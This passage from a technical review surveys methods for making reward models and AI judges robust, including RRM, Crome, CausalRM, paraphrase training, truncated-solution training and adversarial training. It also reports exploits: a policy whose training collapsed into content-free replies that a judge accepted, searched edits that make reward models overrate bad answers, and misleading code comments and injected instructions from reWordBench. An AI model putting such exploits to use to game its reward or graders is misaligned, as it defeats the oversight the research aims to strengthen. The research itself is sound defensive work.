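| What is the capital of Australia? | C (40 words) | D (15 words) |
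| How do I reset my router? | E (120 words) | F (50 words) |

The egg prompt now has six candidate responses, which form 15 pairs:

- A beats B, as in the original data.
- A and B each beat C, D, E and F, because only A and B are about eggs. This gives eight pairs.
- C, D, E and F all tie with one another, which gives six pairs.

The longer response wins every pair in the original data, but only four of the eight pairs with one on-topic response. E is the longest response and a good answer about routers, but in these pairs it loses even to B, a poor answer about eggs.

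Across all three prompts, the longer response wins exactly half of such pairs, 12 of 24. For example, A beats C under the egg prompt but loses to it under the Australia prompt. In a large dataset, each response also wins four of the added pairs and loses four, because each example has two partners and is used as a partner twice. Therefore, no feature of the response alone can predict the winners.

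This greatly weakens the length bonus in a model that ignores the prompt. With the 80% dataset, the average target for "the longer response wins" over the 15 pairs is

$$\frac{0.8 + 8 \times 0.5 + 6 \times 0.5}{15} = 0.52,$$

and the best bonus falls from 1.39 to 0.08.

RRM is a pairwise ranker, not a Bradley-Terry model. It takes the prompt and both responses together as input and outputs the probability that the first response is better, so the training target for a tie is 0.5.

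The method creates 14 new pairs for each original one, and many of them are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary ranker first and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the ranker's probability was at least 0.2 away from the target, which for a tie means 0.7 or more, or 0.3 or less. Adding these pairs to the original 700,000 gave 2.4 million. These totals imply that about a third of the tested pairs passed the filter, so the ordinary ranker often rated one response clearly higher when the pair should have been a tie, or gave the on-topic response too low a probability of being better.

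### Accuracy by category

RewardBench, a standard test, measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Lu and colleagues have since re-run RRM with the same base model, Gemma-2-9B-it, to compare it with their own method, as have Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ordinary training and then with RRM.

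| Experiment | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ranker | 97.77 → 96.51 | 51.54 → 65.57 | 78.54 → 83.90 | 94.58 → 90.62 | 80.61 → 84.15 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, ranker | 97.90 → 97.12 | 63.64 → 71.05 | 77.48 → 74.70 | 85.88 → 87.27 | 81.22 → 82.54 |
| Srivastava and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | 97.26 → 97.21 | 58.85 → 69.15 | 69.30 → 73.13 | 91.17 → 94.35 | 79.14 → 83.46 |
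| Lu and colleagues, Bradley-Terry | 96.37 → 97.21 | 63.37 → 67.98 | 89.73 → 80.95 | 82.88 → 91.40 | 83.09 → 84.38 |

In the original experiment, RRM made the model more accurate on average but less accurate on Chat and Reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts have less influence on mathematics and coding, where answers are objectively right or wrong. That might explain a lack of improvement, but Reasoning improved in all three re-runs. Only Chat Hard, which contains more difficult comparisons, shows a large gain in every row. The other effects seem to depend on the type of model and on the training data, which ranged from about 60,000 to 700,000 pairs.

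The drop in Safety in two of the re-runs may come from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can make an unsafe response the winner because it is on topic, or score a safe response and an unsafe one as a tie. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" can also be mislabeled, because it suits almost any dangerous request but loses under these rules whenever it comes from another prompt. Liu and colleagues propose using a separate safety model to remove such pairs.

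### Effects on trained language models

Developers care about a reward model mainly because of the language models they train with it, so Liu and colleagues tested how their reward model affects a language model's responses. They did this in two ways. In best-of-64 selection, a language model writes 64 responses and the reward model picks one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the language model trains on pairs of its own responses, here the ones the reward model ranks best and worst out of five. The comparison includes ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model.

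| Reward model and use | MT-Bench score | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 64 | – | 57.62 | 40.52 | 2,992 |
| RRM, best of 64 | – | 63.03 | 62.82 | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 7.27 | 41.07 | 33.46 | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 8.39 | 37.13 | 48.29 | 1,559 |
| RRM, DPO | 8.31 | 43.31 | 52.49 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 8.44 | 43.24 | 51.73 | 1,722 |

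MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The win rates come from AlpacaEval-2, where a language model compares the responses with GPT-4's. With DPO, RRM raised the length-adjusted win rate by 19 points but the unadjusted rate by only 2, so most of the improvement comes from winning about as often with responses that are 29% shorter. With best-of-64 selection, the unadjusted rate also rose by more than 5 points.

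In another test, Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. The ordinary reward model then tended to select responses that began with this phrase, but RRM did so less often. Nothing in their method specified which phrase to ignore.

### Whether the artifact's influence is gone

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal link from the artifact to the preference. They give a two-sentence proof. If such a link existed, the preference would still depend on the artifact after accounting for $S$ or for the responses themselves, which they argue contradicts the labels of the added pairs.

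But the original pairs remain in the training data, and if people chose some responses because they were longer, those labels still depend on length. The argument is also about the data rather than what a network learns from them. The rule described earlier, which checks relevance first and then picks the longer of two on-topic responses, fits every added pair. It would still use length in practice, because a language model's candidate responses are nearly always on topic. The evidence that RRM reduces the influence of artifacts therefore comes from experiments.

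Leaving out the ties hardly changed the results. Without them, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.8 points lower, the MT-Bench score was slightly higher (8.44 instead of 8.31), and the responses were the same length. This is surprising because a reward model that gives a large bonus for relevance and a small one for length will choose the right winner in all eight pairs with one on-topic response, so only the ties directly penalise its length bonus. Perhaps networks don't learn such a neat division between relevance and length, or perhaps the filter had already removed most of the informative ties.

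### Crome: changing quality on purpose

RRM teaches a model to tell relevant responses from irrelevant ones, which is a crude distinction. Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to teach finer ones, such as the difference between an accurate answer and a slightly inaccurate one. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that determine the quality of a response, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
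2. It improves rejected responses and worsens chosen ones, changing one attribute at a time. An improved version beats its original, and an original beats its worsened version.
3. A program pairs two responses to the same question, either originals or rewrites, with an unrelated question and labels them a tie.
4. A filter like RRM's removes the easy pairs, which leaves about 3.5 times as many examples as in the original data.

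The rewrites train the model to be sensitive to quality, but they can introduce new spurious features. Making an answer less complete usually makes it shorter, so the model could again learn to reward length. The ties counteract this by pairing both versions with an unrelated question. Neither version is useful there, so the tie label trains the model to ignore the difference in length.

The loss combines both kinds of pair. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between two rewards, it is

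$$L = -\sum_{\text{pairs with a winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ in the first sum is the winner's reward minus the loser's. Srivastava and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. (Their printed formula has an extra minus sign in the second part, presumably by mistake, which would reward large differences.) A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the rewards are equal and 0.95 if they differ by 1.5, so training pulls the two rewards together.

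On RewardBench, Crome had the highest average accuracy for both types of model:

| Crome with Gemma-2-9B-it | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker | 97.54 | 72.30 | 87.14 | 94.39 | 87.84 |
| Bradley-Terry | 96.28 | 65.83 | 84.05 | 95.70 | 85.46 |

The largest gains over Srivastava and colleagues' own runs of RRM were in Safety, where the ranker gained 12.4 points and the Bradley-Terry model gained 10.9. On Chat Hard, the ranker gained 1.3 points and the Bradley-Terry model lost 3.3.

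Part of Crome's advantage over RRM may come from Gemini's knowledge, since RRM only rearranges existing text. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the new responses, the ranker's lead fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. The remaining lead means that access to a strong model is not the whole explanation.

#### Two kinds of tie

Srivastava and colleagues also tried a different kind of tie, which they call causally aligned. The language model rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its original style, and the rewritten and chosen responses then count as equally good. Ties under an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench, while causally aligned ties did best on reWordBench, a version of RewardBench with altered inputs such as paraphrases.

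This difference makes sense. Aligned ties teach the model to ignore style in relevant responses, which is close to what reWordBench tests. But they depend on an accurate rewrite, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the rewrite often didn't match the original's content perfectly, which makes the tie label wrong. Ties under an unrelated question avoid this risk because they don't require a rewrite.

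Every version of Crome with ties did better than one without them. Ties may matter more in Crome than in RRM because Crome has no pairs in which an on-topic response is preferred to an off-topic one, and because its rewrites add spurious features.

#### The cost on ordinary comparisons

On new pairs from Crome's own training dataset, the ordinary ranker scored 74.6%, RRM 75.2% and Crome 74.0%. On reWordBench, their average robust accuracy was 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7%. Compared with the ordinary ranker, Crome was about half a point less accurate on the standard pairs and nearly 13 points more accurate on reWordBench. Some of that half point may not be a real loss, because the ordinary ranker may have gained it by relying on length or style.

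Even with Crome, selecting from more candidate responses made the results less safe, though the effect was smaller than with the other two reward models. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, Srivastava and colleagues measured how often the selected response to a harmful request was itself harmful. With two candidates, the rate was between 32% and 33% for all three reward models. With 32 candidates, it was 42.1% for the ordinary ranker, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

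Srivastava and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so a model could cope with a great many of them. The proof assumes an ideal case in which changing a quality attribute leaves every spurious feature unchanged. But they added ties to Crome because rewrites do change such features, and the proof doesn't cover the ties.

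### Invariance by model design

Another approach changes the model or its loss instead of the preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines the goal as counterfactual invariance, which means that changing a feature such as length would not change the reward. Training for this directly requires developers to name the feature in advance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) avoids this requirement by compressing the model's internal representation, in the hope of keeping only information relevant to preferences.

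CausalRM, a method that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extends the second idea. It converts the network's representation of a prompt and response into two lists of numbers. The first should contain what determines the preference, and the reward is a weighted sum of this list alone. The second should contain everything else. The loss has four parts:

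$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{compression}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reconstruction}} - \lambda_3 L_{\text{adversary}}$$

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss. The compression penalty limits how much information each list can hold, and the reconstruction penalty requires the two lists together to preserve the original representation. The adversary is a small component that learns to predict the preference from the second list, and the minus sign trains the rest of the network to make this prediction fail.

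Length can still affect the reward under this design. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the adversary pushes it out of the second list, but the network can lower the preference loss by putting it in the first. Support for the method therefore has to come from its results.

In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary model and by 1.7 points, to 70.6%, for CausalRM. CausalRM's accuracy was 67.3% without the adversary and 46.0%, worse than guessing, without the compression penalties, so compression seems to matter more.

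CausalRM raised average accuracy on ordinary data from 67.9% to 70.1% for familiar mathematics problems and from 70.6% to 72.3% for familiar dialogues, with slightly larger gains on unfamiliar datasets. But accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.4% on one of the harder mathematics benchmarks. Language models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems in the familiar benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary reward model. The study doesn't compare CausalRM with RRM or Crome, so it doesn't show whether changing the model works better than changing the data.

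Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, measures relevance directly. They first train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response alone. A large prediction error $s$ suggests that the response has little to do with the prompt. The decoder then stays fixed while the reward model trains on

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l + k\,(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $w$ and $l$ again mark the chosen and rejected responses and $k$ sets the strength of the effect. In theory, the resulting reward equals the ordinary one minus $k$ times the prediction error, so irrelevant responses lose points.

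In the test with slightly off-topic rewrites, CARP scored the on-topic version higher 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. On RewardBench, it raised the scores for Chat Hard from 63.4% to 68.9% and Reasoning from 82.9% to 89.9%, but lowered those for Chat from 96.4% to 94.7% and Safety from 89.7% to 88.2%.

Lu and colleagues attribute the loss in Safety to refusals. Declining is often the right response to a dangerous request, but a refusal contains less of the request than a harmful answer does, so the decoder may treat it as off topic. They switched off the relevance term for about the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but this did not fully solve the problem.

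## Paraphrase and truncation in training reward models and AI judges

RRM and Crome add new pairs of responses to a reward model's training data. A simpler approach alters one response at a time. A reworded response usually deserves the same score as the original, so paraphrasing keeps the label. A solution cut off after its first sentence no longer answers the question, so truncation changes the label from correct to incorrect. Training on paraphrases made a reward model less accurate on ordinary inputs, while training on truncated solutions hardly affected an AI judge's accuracy.

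### Twenty-eight changes to reward model inputs

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests leading reward models by altering the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways. Nine controlled changes follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Ten naturalistic changes imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety. Srivastava and colleagues later used the same changes to test Crome.

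Some of these changes make a response slightly worse, so its score may reasonably fall. But if both responses in a pair suffer the same damage, the better one should still win. A typo can therefore be label-preserving for a comparison even if it isn't for a single score. For this reason, Wu and colleagues measure ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher, and report how far it drops. If $y_w$ is the better response to prompt $x$, $y_l$ is the worse one and a tilde marks an altered text, the drop over $m$ pairs is

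$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[r(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_{w,i}) > r(\tilde x_i, \tilde y_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

Opposite changes cancel out in this average, so the drop may understate how many rankings changed.

The researchers tested ten models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. Seven output a score, and three are language models that choose between two responses. The table gives the smallest and largest drops in accuracy among the ten models, in percentage points, for six of the changes. A negative number means accuracy rose.

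| Group | Change | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Put quotation marks around the prompt and responses | −4 | 2 |
| Controlled | Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 3 | 43 |
| Naturalistic | Delete one word from each text | −1 | 4 |
| Naturalistic | Mistype one letter in 30% of words | −6 | 17 |
| Targeted | Swap the answer formats of right and wrong mathematics solutions | −1 | 23 |
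| Targeted | Label each line of correct code "bad" and each line of wrong code "good" | 35 | 86 |

Eight of the ten models did worse than guessing with the misleading code comments. This change is adversarial, but paraphrase alone lowered the accuracy of one popular model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, from 91% to 75%.

RewardBench's mathematics pairs contain a spurious feature. The right solution always puts the final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so a model could rank every pair correctly without checking any mathematics. Swapping the formats lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%.

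The ranking of the seven scoring models was also unstable. The model that was most accurate on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

*HARVE* (2026) found similar weaknesses when it tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of answers, one sound and one designed to exploit a reward model. On average, the models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. But when the exploit removed expressions of uncertainty, one model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time.

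### Training on paraphrases

To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues trained their own on HelpSteer2, a set of conversations in which people had scored the responses. They used Llama-3-70B to write a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of each response $y$. They didn't paraphrase the prompts, because doing so had worked less well in early experiments.

They compared two ways of using the copies. Data augmentation gives each copy the human score $s$ of its original:

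$$L_{\text{aug}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2 + (r(x,\tilde y) - s)^2\big]$$

Regularized training, a form of consistency regularization, instead penalises the difference between the two outputs:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 10, so a disagreement between the two outputs added ten times as much to the loss as an equally large error on the original.

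A simplified example shows how strong this penalty is. Suppose that a feature of a response's style, $z$, is $+1$ or $-1$ and raises or lowers the human score by one point. Paraphrasing replaces it with an unrelated value, $z'$. If the model already predicts the rest of the score perfectly and gives style a weight of $w$, the two losses become

$$L_{\text{aug}} = (1-w)^2 + (1 + w^2), \qquad L_{\text{reg}} = (1-w)^2 + 2\alpha w^2.$$

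Standard training gives $w = 1$. Augmentation gives $w = 1/2$, and regularization gives $w = 1/(1 + 2\alpha)$, which is about 0.05 when $\alpha = 10$. Regularization therefore removes nearly all of the model's reliance on style, even though style affects the human scores.

### Accuracy on original and altered comparisons

The results follow the same order as in this example. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent. The figures for altered inputs are averages over all the changes that apply to each category.

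| Category | Original: standard | Original: augmented | Original: regularized | Altered: standard | Altered: augmented | Altered: regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

Both methods lowered accuracy on the original comparisons in every category and raised it on altered inputs in Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning. Regularization had the larger effect in each case.

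In Safety, both methods lowered accuracy on altered inputs too. The drop from original to altered inputs still shrank, from 9.2 points with standard training to 5.8 with regularization, because accuracy on the originals fell even further. A smaller drop therefore does not always mean a better model. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety did not improve because HelpSteer2 contains no safety examples as such, but Reasoning improved even though the dataset contains no coding or arithmetic examples either.

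Whether regularization is worthwhile elsewhere depends on how often a model's inputs resemble the altered ones. In Chat, it lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on original inputs and raised it by 4.3 on altered ones, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 42% of inputs are altered. The threshold is about 35% for Reasoning and 54% for Chat Hard. These thresholds assume that RewardBench measures ordinary accuracy fairly. The researchers argue that models may have overfitted to its artefacts, such as the answer formats, in which case part of the measured drop does not reflect a real loss of accuracy.

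Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of change. In Chat, regularization reduced the average drop from changes other than paraphrase from 15.9 to 8.3 points. In Chat Hard, it reduced that drop from 17.1 to 8.9 points, but the drop from paraphrase only fell from 6.6 to 6.4. The responses in Chat Hard differ subtly, and a paraphrase may sometimes erase the difference that made one of them better, in which case no training method could recover the right ranking.

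It is unclear how often this happened, because the researchers checked their paraphrases by hand only on a small scale. A more precise figure is available for a different task, paraphrasing instructions for robots, such as where to place an object. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), human checkers found that 25 of 210 paraphrases written by a program had changed the meaning. A filter made of three language models caught 24 of these but also rejected 17 paraphrases that the checkers had accepted.

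### Choosing responses with the regularized model

The regularized model chose better responses than the standard one despite being less accurate on RewardBench. Wu and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-64 selection, as in the tests of RRM, and also fine-tuned a language model on the selected responses. Llama-3-70B rated the results from the regularized model higher in every setting, in up to 59% of cases.

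AI judges often favour longer responses, so the researchers repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The regularized model still won 58% and 57% of comparisons on two sets of prompts when it selected from 64 responses. After fine-tuning, it won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% is too close to 50% to count as an improvement.

Another limitation of these tests is that Llama-3-70B both wrote the training paraphrases and judged the results, so the regularized model may have learned to favour wording that this judge rates highly. Human evaluation could settle this, and the researchers acknowledge that it might add to their findings.

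### Judges trained on truncated solutions

An AI judge can also supply rewards by comparing a response with a reference answer and deciding whether it is correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was producing short replies with no content, yet the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked about 90% of these replies correct.

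They then tested judges with ten content-free replies to questions from five datasets. On average, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these replies and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. Judges trained specifically for this task usually did better.

To fix the problem, the researchers added truncated solutions to an existing training set of 160,000 judged responses. They sampled 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve each step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. This sentence usually restates the task or announces a plan, so they labelled all 20,000 sentences as incorrect. They made sure that none of the ten test replies appeared in the training data.

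An earlier judge is a fair comparison because its developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 examples. The next table also includes a 32-billion-parameter judge trained with the truncated solutions. "Highest" is the highest false acceptance rate for any one reply on any one dataset. Agreement with people is measured with Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure used for essays. VerifyBench and its harder version test judges on responses that people have checked.

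| Judge | Average false acceptances (%) | Highest (%) | Agreement with people | VerifyBench accuracy (%) | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, without truncated solutions | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| 7B, with truncated solutions | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.45 | 84.40 |
| 32B, with truncated solutions | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 95.15 | 86.80 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the 7B judge came from NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, where the average false acceptance rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four datasets, the earlier judge's average rate was already at most 0.1%.

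The 32B judge did worse on NaturalReasoning, where its rate averaged 3.6% and peaked at 5.4%. The researchers did not train a 32B judge without the truncated solutions, so it is unknown how much those solutions helped the larger model.

The new examples made up 11% of the training data and were all labelled incorrect, which could have made the judge too strict. A judge with a low false acceptance rate can also reject many correct responses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by such judges, cites a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

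The 7B judge shows little sign of this. Its agreement with people was 0.01 lower, a negligible difference on a sample of 500 responses. Its accuracy fell by about half a point on VerifyBench but rose by 1.9 points on the harder version. Five of the researchers provided the human verdicts, deciding each case by majority vote.

#### Remedies without training

Zhao and colleagues also tried to make ordinary judges more robust without training them. Removing the question from the judge's input reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances from 87.6% to zero on primary-school mathematics, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote of five verdicts reduced the same model's overall false-acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7B version's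 rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

#### Replies found by a search

A judge that rarely accepts any of ten fixed replies may still wrongly accept new ones. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack that searches a judge's own likely outputs for text that makes it accept wrong answers. The attack raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, although more realistic additions succeeded at most 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not report testing their trained judges against this kind of search.

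### Why paraphrases cost more accuracy

An AI judge can learn to reject truncated solutions without changing its verdicts on complete ones, because a complete solution gives an answer and a truncated one almost never does. Prompt Swap had the same advantage in essay scoring.

The paraphrase penalty, by contrast, affects how the model scores every response in its training data. It penalizes the model for using any feature that paraphrasing changes, including wording and style that people considered when scoring. Some of these features may be spurious, but others help make a response good, and a model that doesn't use them will match people's judgments less often.

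Paraphrases are also more likely than truncated responses to have wrong labels. A paraphrase may be less precise or less well written than the original, so people might score it differently. The label for a response cut to its first sentence would be wrong only if that sentence contained the final answer. This could happen with a very simple question, but it is unlikely because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to reason step by step.

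These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the two studies used different tasks, models and tests. Judging an answer against a reference is also more clear-cut than predicting which response people prefer.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made a more controlled comparison by training the same reward model in several ways on the same preference data. Training penalized one version for scoring paraphrases differently, and another for raising a response's score after a program inserted an unrelated sentence, which should never make a response better.

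Average accuracy on ordinary comparisons was 63.3% with standard training, 62.7% with the paraphrase penalty and 63.4% with the penalty for inserted sentences. The differences are small but in the expected direction. The share of insertions that raised a score fell from 2.33% to 0.03% with the penalty for inserted sentences, but only to 2.23% with the paraphrase penalty.

#### Paraphrasing the instruction instead

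Consistency across paraphrases may reduce accuracy less when the model is not judging the paraphrased text itself. Jeung and colleagues studied reward models that score a robot's progress towards a goal from 1 to 5, based on a recording. Paraphrasing the goal does not change how well the robot did, so the correct score should stay the same.

One study trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across filtered paraphrases of the goal. Without such training, the model judged 20% of recordings both a success and a failure when paraphrases switched between describing an action and describing its result. After training, this fell to 5.7%, and the average error in the model's scores fell from 1.02 to 0.37 points.

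Most of this improvement probably comes from learning to score robots at all. A fairer comparison is with an existing 4-billion-parameter reward model for robots, which gave contradictory outputs on 8.6% of the same recordings and had an average error of 0.46. The model with the variance penalty did better on both measures, so greater consistency did not come with lower accuracy here, but the two models may differ in other ways besides the penalty.

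#### Invariance without sensitivity

A model that ignores rewording can still miss changes that matter. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Rephrasing or lengthening a solution changed both models' rewards by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions typically lowered one model's reward by about 0.8, but the other model's reward usually stayed high. Training on paraphrases would not correct the second model's mistake, because paraphrases provide no examples of mismatched questions.

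### Adversarial training of reward models

Paraphrasing and truncation apply the same kind of change whatever the model's current weaknesses are. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train a second language model to find responses that the reward model overrates. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, $r_1$ and $r_2$. The attacking language model earns

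$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y)$$

if $r_1$ scores its response $y$ above the average for ordinary responses to prompt $x$, and a much lower reward otherwise. With $\lambda$ well above 1, the attacker learns to write responses that $r_1$ rates highly and $r_2$ rates very poorly.

The developers then pair each successful attack with an ordinary response, label the ordinary one as better, and retrain the reward model. This labelling assumes that a large disagreement between $r_1$ and $r_2$ means the response is bad. In an experiment that used a third reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. The labelling rule is therefore reasonable for extreme cases but would be useless for typical responses.

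Human evaluators mostly agreed with these labels. In attacks on three leading reward models, they judged between 79% and 100% of the attacker's responses to be worse than the ordinary responses that the reward models had scored lower.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs in each of two rounds. A language model trained with the resulting reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a standard reward model. RRM also delayed the decline in quality, but by less. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%; it rose 2.9 points in Chat Hard and fell 1.1 points in Chat.

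Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the trained language model worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. The method also takes about three times as much computing as standard training. If both reward models overrate the same bad response, the attacker is not rewarded for finding it.

*ARES* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety. Retraining its reward model on failures found by an automated search raised accuracy from 78.7% to 94.8% on a set of questions that a language model should decline to answer. Accuracy on Chat and Reasoning changed by less than half a percentage point.

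Tamber and colleagues tested whether different kinds of training protect reward models against attacks that edit a rejected response for up to 512 steps, searching for a version that outscores the better response. Simple edits to characters and words succeeded 93.3% of the time against the standard reward model and 92.7% against the one trained on paraphrases. Paraphrase training had helped against reWordBench's fixed changes, but it offered almost no protection against these searched edits.

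Combining four other methods, including training on simple edits, inserted sentences and word swaps chosen to raise the score, reduced the success rate of simple edits to 62.7%. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons was 62.9%, 0.4 points below standard training. An AI judge also preferred the language models trained with these more robust reward models, by 46% to 43% in one comparison and 46% to 40% in another, with the rest ties. But attacks that used a language model to propose natural-looking word substitutions still succeeded 97% of the time.

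## Text classifiers and language models trained on noisy or reworded input

In most ordinary text tasks, training on altered copies lowers scores on unaltered inputs by about five points or less, and it sometimes raises them. Image classifiers have often lost more, but most of the text studies use a fixed set of changes rather than the changes that most harm the model's performance.

### Cyberbullying classifiers

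Moderation systems have to recognise insults in many wordings, partly because people reword them to avoid detection. *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022) tests whether training on reworded insults helps. The researchers trained BERT on 4,789 bullying messages and 72,243 non-bullying ones from Ask.fm, MySpace, Twitter and YouTube.

To alter a message, a program deletes each word in turn and measures how much this changes the output of a separate classifier. It then replaces the most influential words, usually one to three, with a language model's suggestions, such as "dumb" for "stupid". The researchers created up to five altered copies of each bullying message and kept the original label. They trained BERT on the original messages first, then briefly on the originals and copies together.

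The table gives F1 on unaltered messages and the share of altered bullying messages that the classifier detected, both as percentages. In each row, one language model altered both the training and test messages.

| Model that chose the replacements | F1, unaltered | Altered messages detected without augmentation | Altered messages detected with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | – | – |
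| BERT | 53.8 | 39.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT, with the old word partly visible | 54.6 | 42.1 | 60.4 |
| HateBERT, with the old word partly visible | 56.2 | 44.4 | 60.6 |
| BART | 53.6 | 37.8 | 62.1 |

Without augmentation, the classifier detected 53.7% of unaltered bullying messages, so augmentation more than made up for the substitutions. F1 fell by 0.1 to 2.7 points in these four cases and by 4.0 points in another version. Scores without augmentation had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over five runs, so the smaller losses may be due to chance.

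Part of the gain in detection may come from a greater tendency to flag any message rather than from robustness. The researchers copied only bullying messages, which raised their share of the training data from 6% to 28%. The altered test messages were all bullying, so detection rates on them don't measure false alarms. Adding bullying messages written by GPT-2, without word substitutions, also raised detection of altered messages, by about 7 points on average.

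Wrong labels may explain some of the lost F1. One of BERT's suggestions turned "I don't get why people like u" into "I don't get why boys hate u", which is closer to sympathy than to an insult but would still count as bullying under the labelling rule.

### Small changes to word embeddings

Adversarial training can also raise standard accuracy in text tasks, contrary to the image results. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) altered a text's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside a model. These changes can be much smaller than replacing a word.

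Let $X$ be the embeddings of a text and $\delta$ the change to them. FreeLB starts with a small random $\delta$ and moves it $K$ times in the direction that raises the loss, keeping its size below a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\delta_t = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert}\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_{t-1}),\,y\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ shrinks the change if it exceeds the limit. Each step also produces the gradient needed to update the model, with almost no extra computation. Standard adversarial training uses only the last of these gradients, while FreeLB averages all $K$ and then updates the model once.

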